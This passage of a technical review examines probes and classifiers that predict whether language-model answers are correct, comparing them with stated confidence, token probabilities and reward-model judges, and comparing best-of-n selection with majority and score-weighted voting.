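Zhou and colleagues used this difference to build a sampling method called Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling (TACS). It samples answers to a question until 32 of them have a high enough logit gap over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has sampled 256 answers. The team set a different cutoff for each model, using problems from a separate competition. If a question looks easy, nearly every answer qualifies and sampling soon stops. TACS then takes a weighted vote among the answers, with weights that depend on the logit gap over their last 500 tokens. With 40 answers, the most certain has a weight of 40 and the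 least certain a weight of 1.

TACS got 79.54% of questions right, compared with 78.71% for a majority vote among 256 answers, and generated 17.6% as many tokens. The early signal provides the reduction in tokens, much of which comes from drawing fewer answers, since the median question needed only 32. With the reduced sampling and an unweighted vote, accuracy was 78.44%, and weighting the votes by the late signal added 1.10 points. The benefit varied by model, from a gain of 2.1 points for Qwen3-32B to a loss of 0.5 for Gemma 4-26B.

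Accuracy after voting is a poor guide to how well a score ranks answers. Suppose four of five answers give the same wrong result and score 1 each, while the one right answer scores 2. The ranking is perfect, but the wrong result still wins the weighted vote by four to two.

None of the four certainty measures is trained, so the study does not show how well a trained classifier would tell right from wrong answers to the same question. The result still matters for classifiers because researchers usually judge them by the same pooled AUROC, which would also hide a similar weakness. Training might even encourage this weakness if the data has only one answer per question. The classifier would then never be trained on both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so nothing in training would favour signs of correctness over signs of difficulty.

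### Predicting success before there is an answer

Some researchers train classifiers on the question alone. Such a classifier gives every answer to a question the same score, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. Its pooled AUROC therefore shows how well a question's difficulty for a particular model, taken alone, predicts whether that model's answers are correct.

A classifier can predict surprisingly well whether a model's answer will be correct before the model starts writing it. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, and the model's first attempt passed the tests on 40% of them. A logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted which attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. Most of the probes in the previous section did no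 better, even though they had access to the model's reasoning. The tasks and models differ, but an AUROC of 0.88 on a finished trace does not prove that a probe has detected anything about the answer.

Di Cicco tested whether the probe was just measuring prompt length. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the part of each hidden-state value that length predicts, the probe's AUROC was still 0.842. This rules out length as the main explanation, but the probe could still be measuring difficulty, because the tasks range from easy to hard and a hard task can have a short description. With only one attempt per task, Di Cicco could not compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

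*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared similar probes with a stronger baseline, a classifier that uses only the words in the question and gives more weight to rare ones. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. Each answer is the majority vote among five samples.

| Reasoning setting | Answers right | Probe AUROC | Words in the question | Question length |
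|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe outperformed predictions based only on the words in the question by 0.06 to 0.10, much less than its margin over random guessing. The words were even more predictive on LiveCodeBench, where they gave an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model, compared with 0.91 for the probe. Di Cicco's comparison with prompt length may therefore make the hidden states look more informative than they are.

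The probe also became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer, perhaps because the outcome then depends more on the reasoning itself. The AUROCs at the high setting are noisy, because the model got 28 of the 30 AIME problems right and a third of the average AUROC depends on the two it got wrong. A small neural network recovered some of the loss, with an AUROC of 0.76. But the probe also declined in a test on 2,975 problems from American school maths competitions, where the correlation between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

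#### Difficulty for people and for models

Those competition problems have difficulty ratings based on how students did, so Lugoloobi and colleagues could compare difficulty for students with difficulty for the model. Probes predicted the human ratings better (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). The two kinds of difficulty also matched less closely as GPT-OSS reasoned for longer and solved more of the problems that students find hard.

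Even so, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. These probes therefore measure something specific to the model as well as a problem's general difficulty, but both still concern the question and not any particular answer.

#### From trivia to arithmetic

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for a single direction in the hidden states that would predict success on any subject. They asked six models trivia questions and recorded each model's hidden state at the end of each question. For each model, they then subtracted the average state for questions it went on to answer wrongly from the average for those it went on to answer correctly, which gave the direction. About 160 questions were enough to find a fairly good one.

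They compared this with asking the model for its confidence and with a logistic regression on an embedding of the question from a separate OpenAI model, which has no access to the hidden states. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models, with all training done on trivia.

| Test questions | Direction in hidden states | Question embedding | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
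| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the question embedding predicted correctness better than the hidden states for five of the six models, so much of what the probe detects there is available from the question. On cities, the hidden states did better for every model, which suggests that they also contain more general information about the model's knowledge.

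None of the methods worked well on GSM8K. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the direction had an AUROC of 0.499. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that knowing facts and doing arithmetic produce different patterns in the hidden states. But directions trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well there, so success in maths can be predicted from the question to some extent. The models got only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems right, which is low for models of this kind and suggests that they answered with little or no written working.

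### Why a good ranking can select nothing

A probe that predicts success before the reasoning has finished might seem a good way to choose which line of reasoning to continue. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, prove that it need not be. They split the chance that a line of reasoning z on a question x will succeed into two parts:

V(z) = μ(x) + ν(z)

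Here μ(x) is the average chance of success on the question, and ν(z) is how far this line of reasoning is above or below that average. A score that depends only on μ(x) and rises with it has the highest AUROC between questions of any score based on the question alone, because questions with a higher chance of success yield more right answers for every wrong one. But all lines of reasoning on the same question share μ(x), so they all get the same score, and choosing the one with the highest score amounts to choosing at random.

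The proof also shows that if a score is always within ε of the true chance of success, the highest-scored candidate's chance is at most 2ε below the best candidate's. Suppose the chances for one question's candidates range from 0.35 to 0.45. A score accurate to within 0.1 would be excellent for comparing questions, but here it guarantees only a loss of at most 0.2, twice the gap between the best and worst candidates.

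Wang and colleagues observed this problem in a version of GPT-2 that does its intermediate reasoning in hidden states instead of words. They added random noise to these states to produce several lines of reasoning on each GSM8K problem, then used trained classifiers to choose among them. The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.86 between problems, but among lines of reasoning for the same problem, the correlation between their scores and the actual chances of success was only about 0.1.

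GPT-2 got 42.3% of the problems right without any selection. For 53.3% of them, at least one of 16 attempts was right, so a perfect selector could have gained 11 points. The best of 90 combinations of classifier and search method was 0.9 points worse than no selection, with a 95% interval from 4.7 points worse to 2.9 points better. Training a classifier to rank alternatives for the same problem did not close the gap. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 and this way of generating alternatives is unusual, so selection may well work better with other models and methods. But the experiment shows that a classifier can have an AUROC above 0.8 and still be of little use for choosing between attempts at the same problem.

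### Evidence of more than difficulty

Some probes do distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested six diffusion language models, which start with a sequence of blanks and fill in or revise many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. The models wrote short Python programs, and the study used only problems on which a model had both passed and failed. The probe was again the difference between the average hidden states for passing and failing programs. The best within-question AUROC for each model was between about 0.68 and 0.82.

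In later experiments, the team also subtracted each problem's average hidden state before fitting the probe. This removes everything that the attempts at a problem have in common, including the problem's difficulty. The within-question AUROC was 0.842 on DiffuCoder-7B and 0.677 on Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model.

A probe could still succeed here by recognising a messy style that tends to go with failure. To test this, Miglani and colleagues made small changes to programs, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and fed the resulting programs to DiffuCoder. The probe distinguished passing from failing versions with AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two benchmarks. Style can hardly explain this, because the versions differ by only a symbol or two.

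The reported figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team used those same scores to choose the best layer. The 0.842 also comes from only 95 attempts at 19 problems. It is much better than the within-question results of Zhou and colleagues, but training may not be the reason, since token entropy, which needs no training, scored 0.838 on the same DiffuCoder attempts. Errors in short programs may be easier to detect than errors in long mathematical reasoning.

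#### Does the model represent its own correctness?

Results in Kazei (2026), *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, suggest that hidden states may sometimes add very little to predictions based on the question alone. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions and trained probes on the hidden state just before the answer. For comparison, Kazei trained classifiers on the question's words, on features such as its length and any year it mentions, on its subject, and on a label for its expected difficulty. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers. It was 3.0 points more accurate on questions about facts from before the model's training cutoff, but 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure facts among them. All three differences are within the variation between test folds.

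The same method worked better for predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer, where the probe's margin was 7.4 points. Kazei argues that this difference makes sense because refusing is something the model does, so the computation that leads to it must appear somewhere in the hidden states. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and a model can give a wrong answer without representing anywhere that it is wrong.

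The argument shows that a model need not represent its own correctness, but Kazei's results for Llama 3.2 3B suggest that some models do. On PopQA and TriviaQA, two other sets of factual questions, Llama's hidden states added 24.9 and 21.3 points to what could be predicted from the question alone, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the gain remained after Kazei removed the questions that Llama refused to answer. Size does not seem to explain the difference, since the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects that the difference comes from a stage in Llama's training that taught it to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently but wrongly.

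The argument is also weaker for reasoning than for facts, because a model can check one line of a written calculation against another, whereas it may have nothing to compare a misremembered birth year with. Kazei's probes used only the hidden state from before the answer, so they could not have detected the result of any such check.

### When difficulty is enough

A difficulty signal is enough when the decision is about the question and not about a particular answer. One such decision is which model to use. Lugoloobi and colleagues had a pool of three models, one of them at three reasoning settings, with a probe for each option. For every question, they chose the option with the highest value of

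p − λc

where p is the probe's estimate of the chance of success, c is the usual cost, and λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of the best option at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025 it matched the best option's 93.3% while saving about a third. On GSM8K, the probes led to a cheap maths model that was as accurate as the most expensive option at about a seventh of the cost. The team reports results for many values of λ, whereas a user would have to choose one in advance.

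A difficulty signal can also help decide how many answers to sample, as TACS shows, and which questions to pass to a person. It does not help choose the best of several answers to one question or weight their votes, because it gives them all the same score. For the same reason, it is useless as a training reward in methods that compare answers to the same question.

Deciding whether to accept a single answer falls in between. In the two-question example, someone who accepted only answers with a score of 1 would discard nine wrong answers and one right one. The share of right answers would rise from 50% to 90%, even though the score contains no information about individual answers. But the one wrong answer to the easy question would still be accepted. The benefit also depends on a mixture of easy and hard questions. If all the questions were about equally hard for the model, the same signal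 would hardly help, even if its AUROC had been high on a more varied benchmark.

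## Are they better than the model's stated confidence, its probabilities or a trained judge?

When tested on the kind of problem they were trained on, correctness classifiers usually predict errors better than the model's stated confidence or its token probabilities. They do about as well as fine-tuned judges with hundreds or thousands of times more parameters. On other kinds of problem, the untrained methods often do better. Few of these comparisons are fair, because the classifier is normally trained on thousands of labelled answers that the other methods don't use.

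### What each rival measures

A model generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of the answer, so the number may not match its actual chance of being right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that stated confidence predicts whether a model will answer or abstain much better than it predicts whether the answer is right. On a scale from 1 to 10, many answers also get the same rating, which makes them hard to rank.

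The summed log-probability of the last few tokens measures how predictable the end of the answer was to the model. If the last three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the sum of their natural logarithms is −0.38, and a less predictable ending would have a lower sum. A wrong answer also scores high if the model gave its last tokens high probabilities. Piotrowski and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 8B solved simple linear equations, higher log-probabilities over the last one to eight tokens were associated with more errors.

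A judge is a language model that reads the question and the answer. The simplest kind only needs a prompt asking whether the answer is correct. Its verdict is one word, but the probabilities behind that word give a finer score:

p(YES) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the judge assigns 0.72 to "yes" and 0.08 to "no", the score is 0.9. Outcome reward models are also judges, but they are usually fine-tuned on other models' answers. A separate judge may have information that the answering model lacks, whereas a probe on the answering model can use only what that model has computed.

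### LiLaVe against all three

LiLaVe, the probe from the apple example, is the only classifier here that its developers tested against the model's stated confidence, its probabilities and a trained judge at once. Its gradient-boosted trees score 80 hidden states per answer, taken from the last layer and the second, fourth, eighth and sixteenth from the end, and also use each state's layer and position. Averaging the scores worked better than taking the highest or lowest. For each set of problems, Piotrowski and colleagues trained LiLaVe on 5,000 answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to 1,000 questions, which provided 400,000 labelled hidden states.

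The table gives AUROCs. GSM-Symbolic rewrites GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, and its p2 version adds two clauses to each. Both reward models were based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Problems | Log-probabilities | Self-rating | Reward model (Mistral data) | Reward model (DeepSeek data) | LiLaVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
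| GSM-Symbolic p2 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Linear equations | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| MATH500 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

LiLaVe did better than self-rating and log-probabilities on every set, usually by a wide margin. The better reward model was slightly ahead of it on three sets and slightly behind on two, and their averages were almost the same (0.86 and 0.87).

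The methods differed in their training data. LiLaVe learned from Llama's own answers to the same kind of problem. The reward models had fifty times as many examples, but these came from other models' answers. Self-rating and log-probabilities had no training, although the LiLaVe team chose the number of final tokens that gave the log-probabilities the best AUROC on each test set, which inflates their score. Training alone can make a large difference. On MATH-500, the classifier that Yu and colleagues trained on token probabilities did far better than a plain average of the log-probabilities. Yu and colleagues used different models, but their result suggests that much of LiLaVe's lead over log-probabilities on MATH-500 could come from training rather than access to hidden states.

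#### Without training data from the same benchmark

Piotrowski and colleagues also tested LiLaVe on problems unlike its training data, where it lost part of its advantage. Each row below is a training set.

| Training data | GSM8K | Linear equations | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Linear equations | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| MATH | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

The paper describes the transfer as excellent, but its table supports this only for the classifier trained on GSM8K, which did better than both untrained methods, self-rating and log-probabilities, on the other two datasets. In the other four transfers, either self-rating or log-probabilities did better than the classifier. The classifier trained on MATH was close to guessing on linear equations, where log-probabilities reached 0.81.

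The team also had Llama read answers written by Phi-3.5-mini, another small model, and applied the LiLaVe trained for Llama to Llama's hidden states. The average AUROC over the five sets of problems was 0.85, compared with 0.86 for a LiLaVe trained on Phi's own hidden states. Most of the signal is therefore available to another model that reads the text, and LiLaVe in this set-up is a judge that takes little compute.

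#### Using the scores

LiLaVe's AUROCs are calculated over answers to different questions, so they may partly reflect how hard the questions are. The voting results are more informative, because a score can improve a vote only by separating answers to the same question. Weighting votes by LiLaVe's scores gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote on all four sets tested. The gain was largest on MATH and slight on the two GSM-Symbolic sets. Another method sampled one answer first and held a vote only if its score was low. With small budgets, this was more accurate than voting on every question.

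The scores were more useful for deciding when to ask for a correction. Piotrowski and colleagues told the model that its solution contained mistakes and asked for a new one. Sending this message after every answer lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, which is unsurprising, since the message was false whenever the answer was right. Sending it only after answers with low LiLaVe scores raised accuracy substantially on linear equations and GSM-Symbolic p2, and a little on the other two sets. These gains are for the best cutoff on each set, so a cutoff chosen in advance would probably produce smaller ones.

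### Stated confidence on factual questions

The most thorough comparison with stated confidence uses factual questions. Xi and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four collections and had two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, answer each question ten times and state a confidence from 1 to 100. They trained a logistic regression on the hidden state just before the answer, using 10,000 questions from one collection, TriviaQA. The table shows the results for Qwen.

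| Questions | Answers right | Calibration error: stated | Calibration error: probe | Answers with a usable stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 98.0% |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 90.3% |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 72.3% |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 84.9% |

The probe's probabilities fell when the base rate dropped from 73% on the training collection to 27% on EntityQuestions, so always predicting the training base rate cannot explain its low calibration error. The probe also ranked answers better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.812 on EntityQuestions. But it mainly detected which questions the model could answer. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer came up.

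*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found, in three domains, that the best linear probe on each open model outperformed stated confidence. Neither study gave stated confidence the same labelled data as the probe in its main comparison.

Xi and colleagues then partly corrected this imbalance by training the model to state better confidence numbers. They sampled 20 answers to each training question, scored them with the probe and replaced the model's stated confidence with those scores. In one trace, the model named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe scored the answer 0.665, so the team changed the 85 to 66. A second language model removed traces whose wording no longer fitted the new number, and the team fine-tuned a base version of Qwen on the rest.

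After training, the calibration error of stated confidence was 0.024 on TriviaQA. On the other three collections, which were unfamiliar, it averaged 0.113, down from 0.542 before training. The probe's average error on those three was still about half as large, at 0.056. Most of the probe's original advantage in calibration therefore came from stated confidence not having been trained for calibration.

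### Detecting a mistake without predicting the result

A probe can detect something that the model's stated confidence misses and still not predict whether the answer will be right. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave four small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with two to four steps, secretly replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, and had the models continue. The wrong value was one too high, ten times too large, in the wrong unit, or came from the wrong operation or percentage. They tested one of the models both with and without its reasoning mode.

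Linear probes distinguished corrupted from clean reasoning almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.997. The best measure based on token probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69. The models without reasoning mode never expressed doubt in words, and when asked for a confidence score, they gave either extremely high or extremely low ones. Answers with the highest confidence scores were wrong about as often as those with the lowest.

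The probe did no better than chance at predicting failure. Among corrupted problems, its AUROC for predicting whether the corruption would turn a right final answer into a wrong one was between 0.47 and 0.53. The probe's score was high whether the model carried the wrong number forward or recomputed it.

Goel and colleagues interpret this as the model knowing about an error without saying so. The near-perfect AUROCs are weaker evidence for this than they appear. A probe on the average of the input embeddings, taken before the model had computed anything, reached about 0.91, so unusual digits and units reveal many of the corruptions. Probes on later layers generalised to kinds of error left out of their training, with AUROCs of at least 0.916, which is better evidence that they detect more than surface clues.

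The failure result also shows less than it might seem to, because the team trained the probe to detect corruption and then used the same probe to predict failure. A probe trained on final correctness might have done better. There were also few cases to learn from. Each model appears to have answered 86 problems per condition and got at most 31% right without corruption, so at most about 27 answers could have changed from right to wrong. The comparison is also uneven because only the probe had labelled examples to train on.

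Acting on the probe's warnings helped little. On 65 corrupted problems, regenerating the suspect step corrected 21 of Qwen2.5-3B's final answers but made 16 correct ones wrong. Sampling four continuations and keeping the one whose hidden state the probe rated least suspicious corrected four answers and made one wrong. Adding an instruction to recheck changed nothing.

### A judge and a probe from the same computation

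*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) directly compares a probe with a prompted judge. Three open models solved problems from GSM8K and MATH, then judged their own answers. The judge's score was p(YES), the probability the model gave to the verdict YES. The probe used the same prompt and forward pass, but its input was the activations of 32 attention heads at the point where the verdict appears. Five small neural networks turned these activations into a score. The table shows AUROCs, including those of a probe trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

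| Model and test | Answers wrong | Judge | Probe | Probe trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 |

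The probe had a higher AUROC than the judge in five of six cases, and its lead was largest for Llama, the weakest judge. AUROC understates the probe's advantage for someone who can check only a few answers. Gemma got 80 of 1,319 GSM8K problems wrong. The 5% of answers that the probe scored lowest included 39 of those errors, while the judge's lowest 5% included 21. For Qwen on GSM8K, where the judge had a slightly higher AUROC, the probe's lowest 5% included 40% of the errors and the judge's included 31%.

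When the training data came from the other dataset, the judge did better in five of six comparisons. That test also used a different numerical precision for the model's weights and a different limit on answer length, so the new problems may not be the only reason for this result. Someone without labelled answers from their own task would do better to use the judge.

The probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers, whereas the judge was given none. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge this and say a fairer test would train the same classifier on p(YES) and other output features. They trained one on seven simple features of the written solution, such as its length, the number of digits and the size of the final answer. On MATH, its AUROC was at most about 0.80 for each model, well below the probe's 0.87 to 0.91. Labels alone therefore don't explain the probe's result, though a classifier that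 combined these features with p(YES) might come closer. Even when trained on GSM8K, the seven-feature classifier reached 0.771 for Llama on MATH, better than Llama's own judgment.

### Reward models with similar training

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, came closest to giving both sides the same data. Their classifier, SWIFT, joins the hidden states of all layers for each token and uses a linear function to compute two numbers, a reward r and a weight g between 0 and 1. The score for the whole answer is a weighted average:

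R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t

If one token has a reward of 2 and a weight of 0.9, and another has a reward of −1 and a weight of 0.1, the score is 1.7. Training gives the most informative tokens the largest weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters.

Guo and colleagues trained it on eight answers to each of 6,000 questions per dataset. They then fine-tuned Eurus-7B, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, on the same datasets and the same models' solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by taking the highest-scored answer, averaged over three models and samples of 4, 16 and 64 answers.

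| Problems | Eurus-7B as released | Eurus-7B after fine-tuning | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 51.0 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | 84.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |

Fine-tuning Eurus cut SWIFT's lead on GSM8K from 4.2 points to 0.6 but made almost no difference on MATH. Eurus's original training had also included both datasets, so a shortage of relevant data probably doesn't explain the remaining gap on MATH. This comparison covers only one reward model and one fine-tuning recipe.

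### Judging each step

A process reward model is a judge that scores each step of the reasoning instead of the whole answer. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues built a probe for the same job in *ReProbe* (2025), presented at ICLR 2026 as *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*. The probe is a one-layer transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters. It processes the hidden states of all layers for every token in a step, averages the results and outputs the probability that the step is correct.

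The training data was 32,000 solutions to competition maths problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the answering model labelled each step, with access to the correct answer. The table gives average precision at finding wrong steps in Qwen3-8B's reasoning.

| Scorer | Parameters | Training solutions | Maths | Planning and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | none | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| Probability of the step | none | none | 0.174 | 0.418 |
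| Skywork-PRM | 1.5 billion | undisclosed | 0.281 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800k | 7 billion | 265,000 | 0.500 | 0.594 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 7 billion | up to 860,000 | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| ReProbe, DeepSeek-R1 labels | under 10 million | 32,000 | 0.488 | 0.639 |
| ReProbe, the model's own labels | under 10 million | 32,000 | 0.498 | 0.667 |

ReProbe nearly matched the best reward models on maths and did better on planning and general knowledge, which those models did not specialise in. The comparison is fairer than most because one of the reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800k, was trained on the same collection of problems as ReProbe. But ReProbe's training examples came from the model being tested. Ni and colleagues also used some general-knowledge questions to choose the best version of the probe, so some of those tasks were not entirely new to it.

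The results are less favourable to ReProbe when the model reasons in its own free-form style. For Qwen3-32B, ReProbe's overall average precision was 0.585, compared with 0.613 for the best reward model. Using the scores to choose among ten answers from Qwen3-1.7B gave an average accuracy of 63.0% with the best reward model and 60.6% with either ReProbe or a simple probability score that needs no training. A single answer was right 52.8% of the time.

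Combining ReProbe with the reward model works better than using either alone. On MATH, a logistic regression on both scores reached an average precision of 0.613, compared with 0.586 for the reward model. ReProbe can also act as a filter, passing only suspicious steps to the reward model. On MATH, this cut the reward model's work by 56% without lowering average precision.

### What a judge costs

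Log-probabilities need almost no extra computation, and a stated confidence takes a few extra tokens. A self-judge has to process the answer once more, but the model is already in memory. A separate reward model either needs its own GPU memory or has to be loaded and unloaded, which takes time. LiLaVe avoids this by running on a CPU, where it also trains in about 15 minutes.

The difference in speed depends heavily on the software. ReProbe took 13 or 14 seconds to score 500 MATH answers, while the two best reward models took 34 and 37 seconds and several others took four to six minutes. One reward model with 1.5 billion parameters took 17 seconds, and another of the same size took more than eight minutes. ReProbe was about 2.6 times as fast as its strongest rival, much less than the difference in size would suggest. These times exclude generating the answers.

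Labelling a probe's training data can cost more than the computing needed to train it. Ni and colleagues report that training ReProbe takes four GPU-hours, but they put the cost of labelling at about $200 in one place and more than $2,000 in another. A probe also has to be retrained for each answering model, while a reward model can score text from any model. Judges are also getting smaller. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) describes 400-million-parameter models that compete with models over 175 times larger on reasoning and safety tasks, though they are predicting which of two responses people would prefer, not whether an answer is correct.

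### Stronger judges

The judges in these comparisons are weak by current standards, and most have only 7 to 13 billion parameters. Gulati and Wunder note that they did not test frontier models. A current frontier model would probably judge school maths far better than an 8-billion-parameter model judges itself, so the leads reported here are weak evidence of how a small probe would compare with a frontier judge.

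But a stronger judge is not always more reliable. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tested whether two judges could solve the tasks they were assessing. The frontier judge solved a problem about time intervals in only one of three attempts, and its own solutions contained variants of a bug it had praised in the work it was judging. The smaller judge solved the problem all three times and was not misled by the bug. Three attempts are very few, but the test is easy to repeat with more because running it on all the tasks cost only about 15 pence for the frontier judge and 3 pence for the smaller one.

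## Does choosing the highest-scored answer beat a majority vote?

Choosing the single highest-scored answer often does no better than a majority vote, and with many samples it can do worse. Weighting the votes by score is usually safer and tends to add a few percentage points of accuracy. Part of that gain can come from avoiding unfinished answers, which doesn't require a classifier.

### Three ways to choose

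Suppose a model answers the apple problem five times. Three answers are $350,000, because the model multiplied $35 by the number of apples instead of the number of boxes. Two are $7,000, which is right. A classifier then scores all five.

| Answer | Votes | Scores | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350,000 | 3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6 |
| $7,000 | 2 | 0.6, 0.7 | 1.3 |

A majority vote returns $350,000. Best-of-n returns the answer with the highest single score, $7,000. A score-weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer and returns the one with the largest total, also $7,000.

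Now suppose the model answers a sixth time and gives $200, having confused the number of boxes with the money, and the classifier wrongly scores this 0.9. Best-of-n switches to $200, while the majority vote still returns $350,000 and the weighted vote still returns $7,000. All three methods can pick different answers only if there are at least six samples, because the weighted-vote winner must have at least two votes to outweigh a single higher score, and the majority winner must then have at least three.

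### Why more samples can make best-of-n worse

Each extra sample is another chance to draw a wrong answer with a very high score. Suppose 49% of a model's answers to a question are right and score 0.8, 49% are wrong and score 0.3, and 2% are wrong but score 0.95. Best-of-n picks a right answer if the n samples include at least one right answer and none of the 2%, which has probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ. That is 49% for one sample, 86% for four, 52% for 32 and 8% for 128.

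The same 2% would hardly affect a weighted vote. Even if every wrong answer were identical, so that a plain majority vote tended to fail, the right answer would have more than twice the total score of the wrong one.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with their 6-billion-parameter verifier rose until they sampled about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) saw a similar decline in some tests of stable rank, an untrained score that measures how many directions a response's hidden states spread over. They point out that an elaborate wrong answer can have an unusually high stable rank, and that a larger sample is more likely to include one. A majority vote benefits from a larger sample because correct responses tend to reach the same answer, while errors vary.

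Choosing the highest-scored answer has given mixed results with small trained classifiers. Xi and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers per factual question and took the one their linear probe scored highest. Its accuracy stayed close to that of a majority vote at every number of samples, while the share of questions with at least one right answer rose further above both. *TrajSelector* (2025) reports that a verifier with 600 million parameters, which takes as input the hidden states at the end of each reasoning step, beat a majority vote by 4.6% with 32 samples.

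### One-Token Verification

*One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of the three methods. Its classifier, OTV, is a small set of weights added to the language model. These weights are active only when the program inserts a special token, so they don't change how the model reasons. At that token, the model can use the intermediate results stored for every earlier token at every layer, whereas an ordinary probe usually uses only one hidden state or an average. A small neural network then converts the result into a score between 0 and 1.

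OTV can score a trace at any point, so it needs a training target for every token. Zhuang and colleagues used only the correctness of the final answer, y, which is 1 or 0:

c = 0.5 + (y − 0.5) × t/T

Here t is the token's position and T is the length of the trace. The target starts at 0.5 and moves steadily towards 1 for a right trace or 0 for a wrong one, so halfway through it is 0.75 or 0.25.

The team sampled 128 traces per problem. For the weighted vote, they averaged OTV's scores over the last 100 tokens of each trace and discarded the lower-scoring half. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

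| Model and test | One answer | Majority vote | OTV best-of-128 | OTV weighted vote | Any of 128 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 60.3 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 83.3 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 66.5 | 53.9 | 69.3 | 83.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 51.8 | 66.7 | 63.2 | 70.8 | 83.8 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2025 | 36.4 | 41.8 | 47.1 | 49.6 | 68.8 |

OTV's top choice did worse than a plain majority vote in three of the four cases. The weighted vote, using the same classifier and the same number of samples, beat both in all four cases. It also beat the majority vote for a third model, Qwen3-8B, by 2.3 and 5.4 points. The average gain across the three models was 5.1 points.

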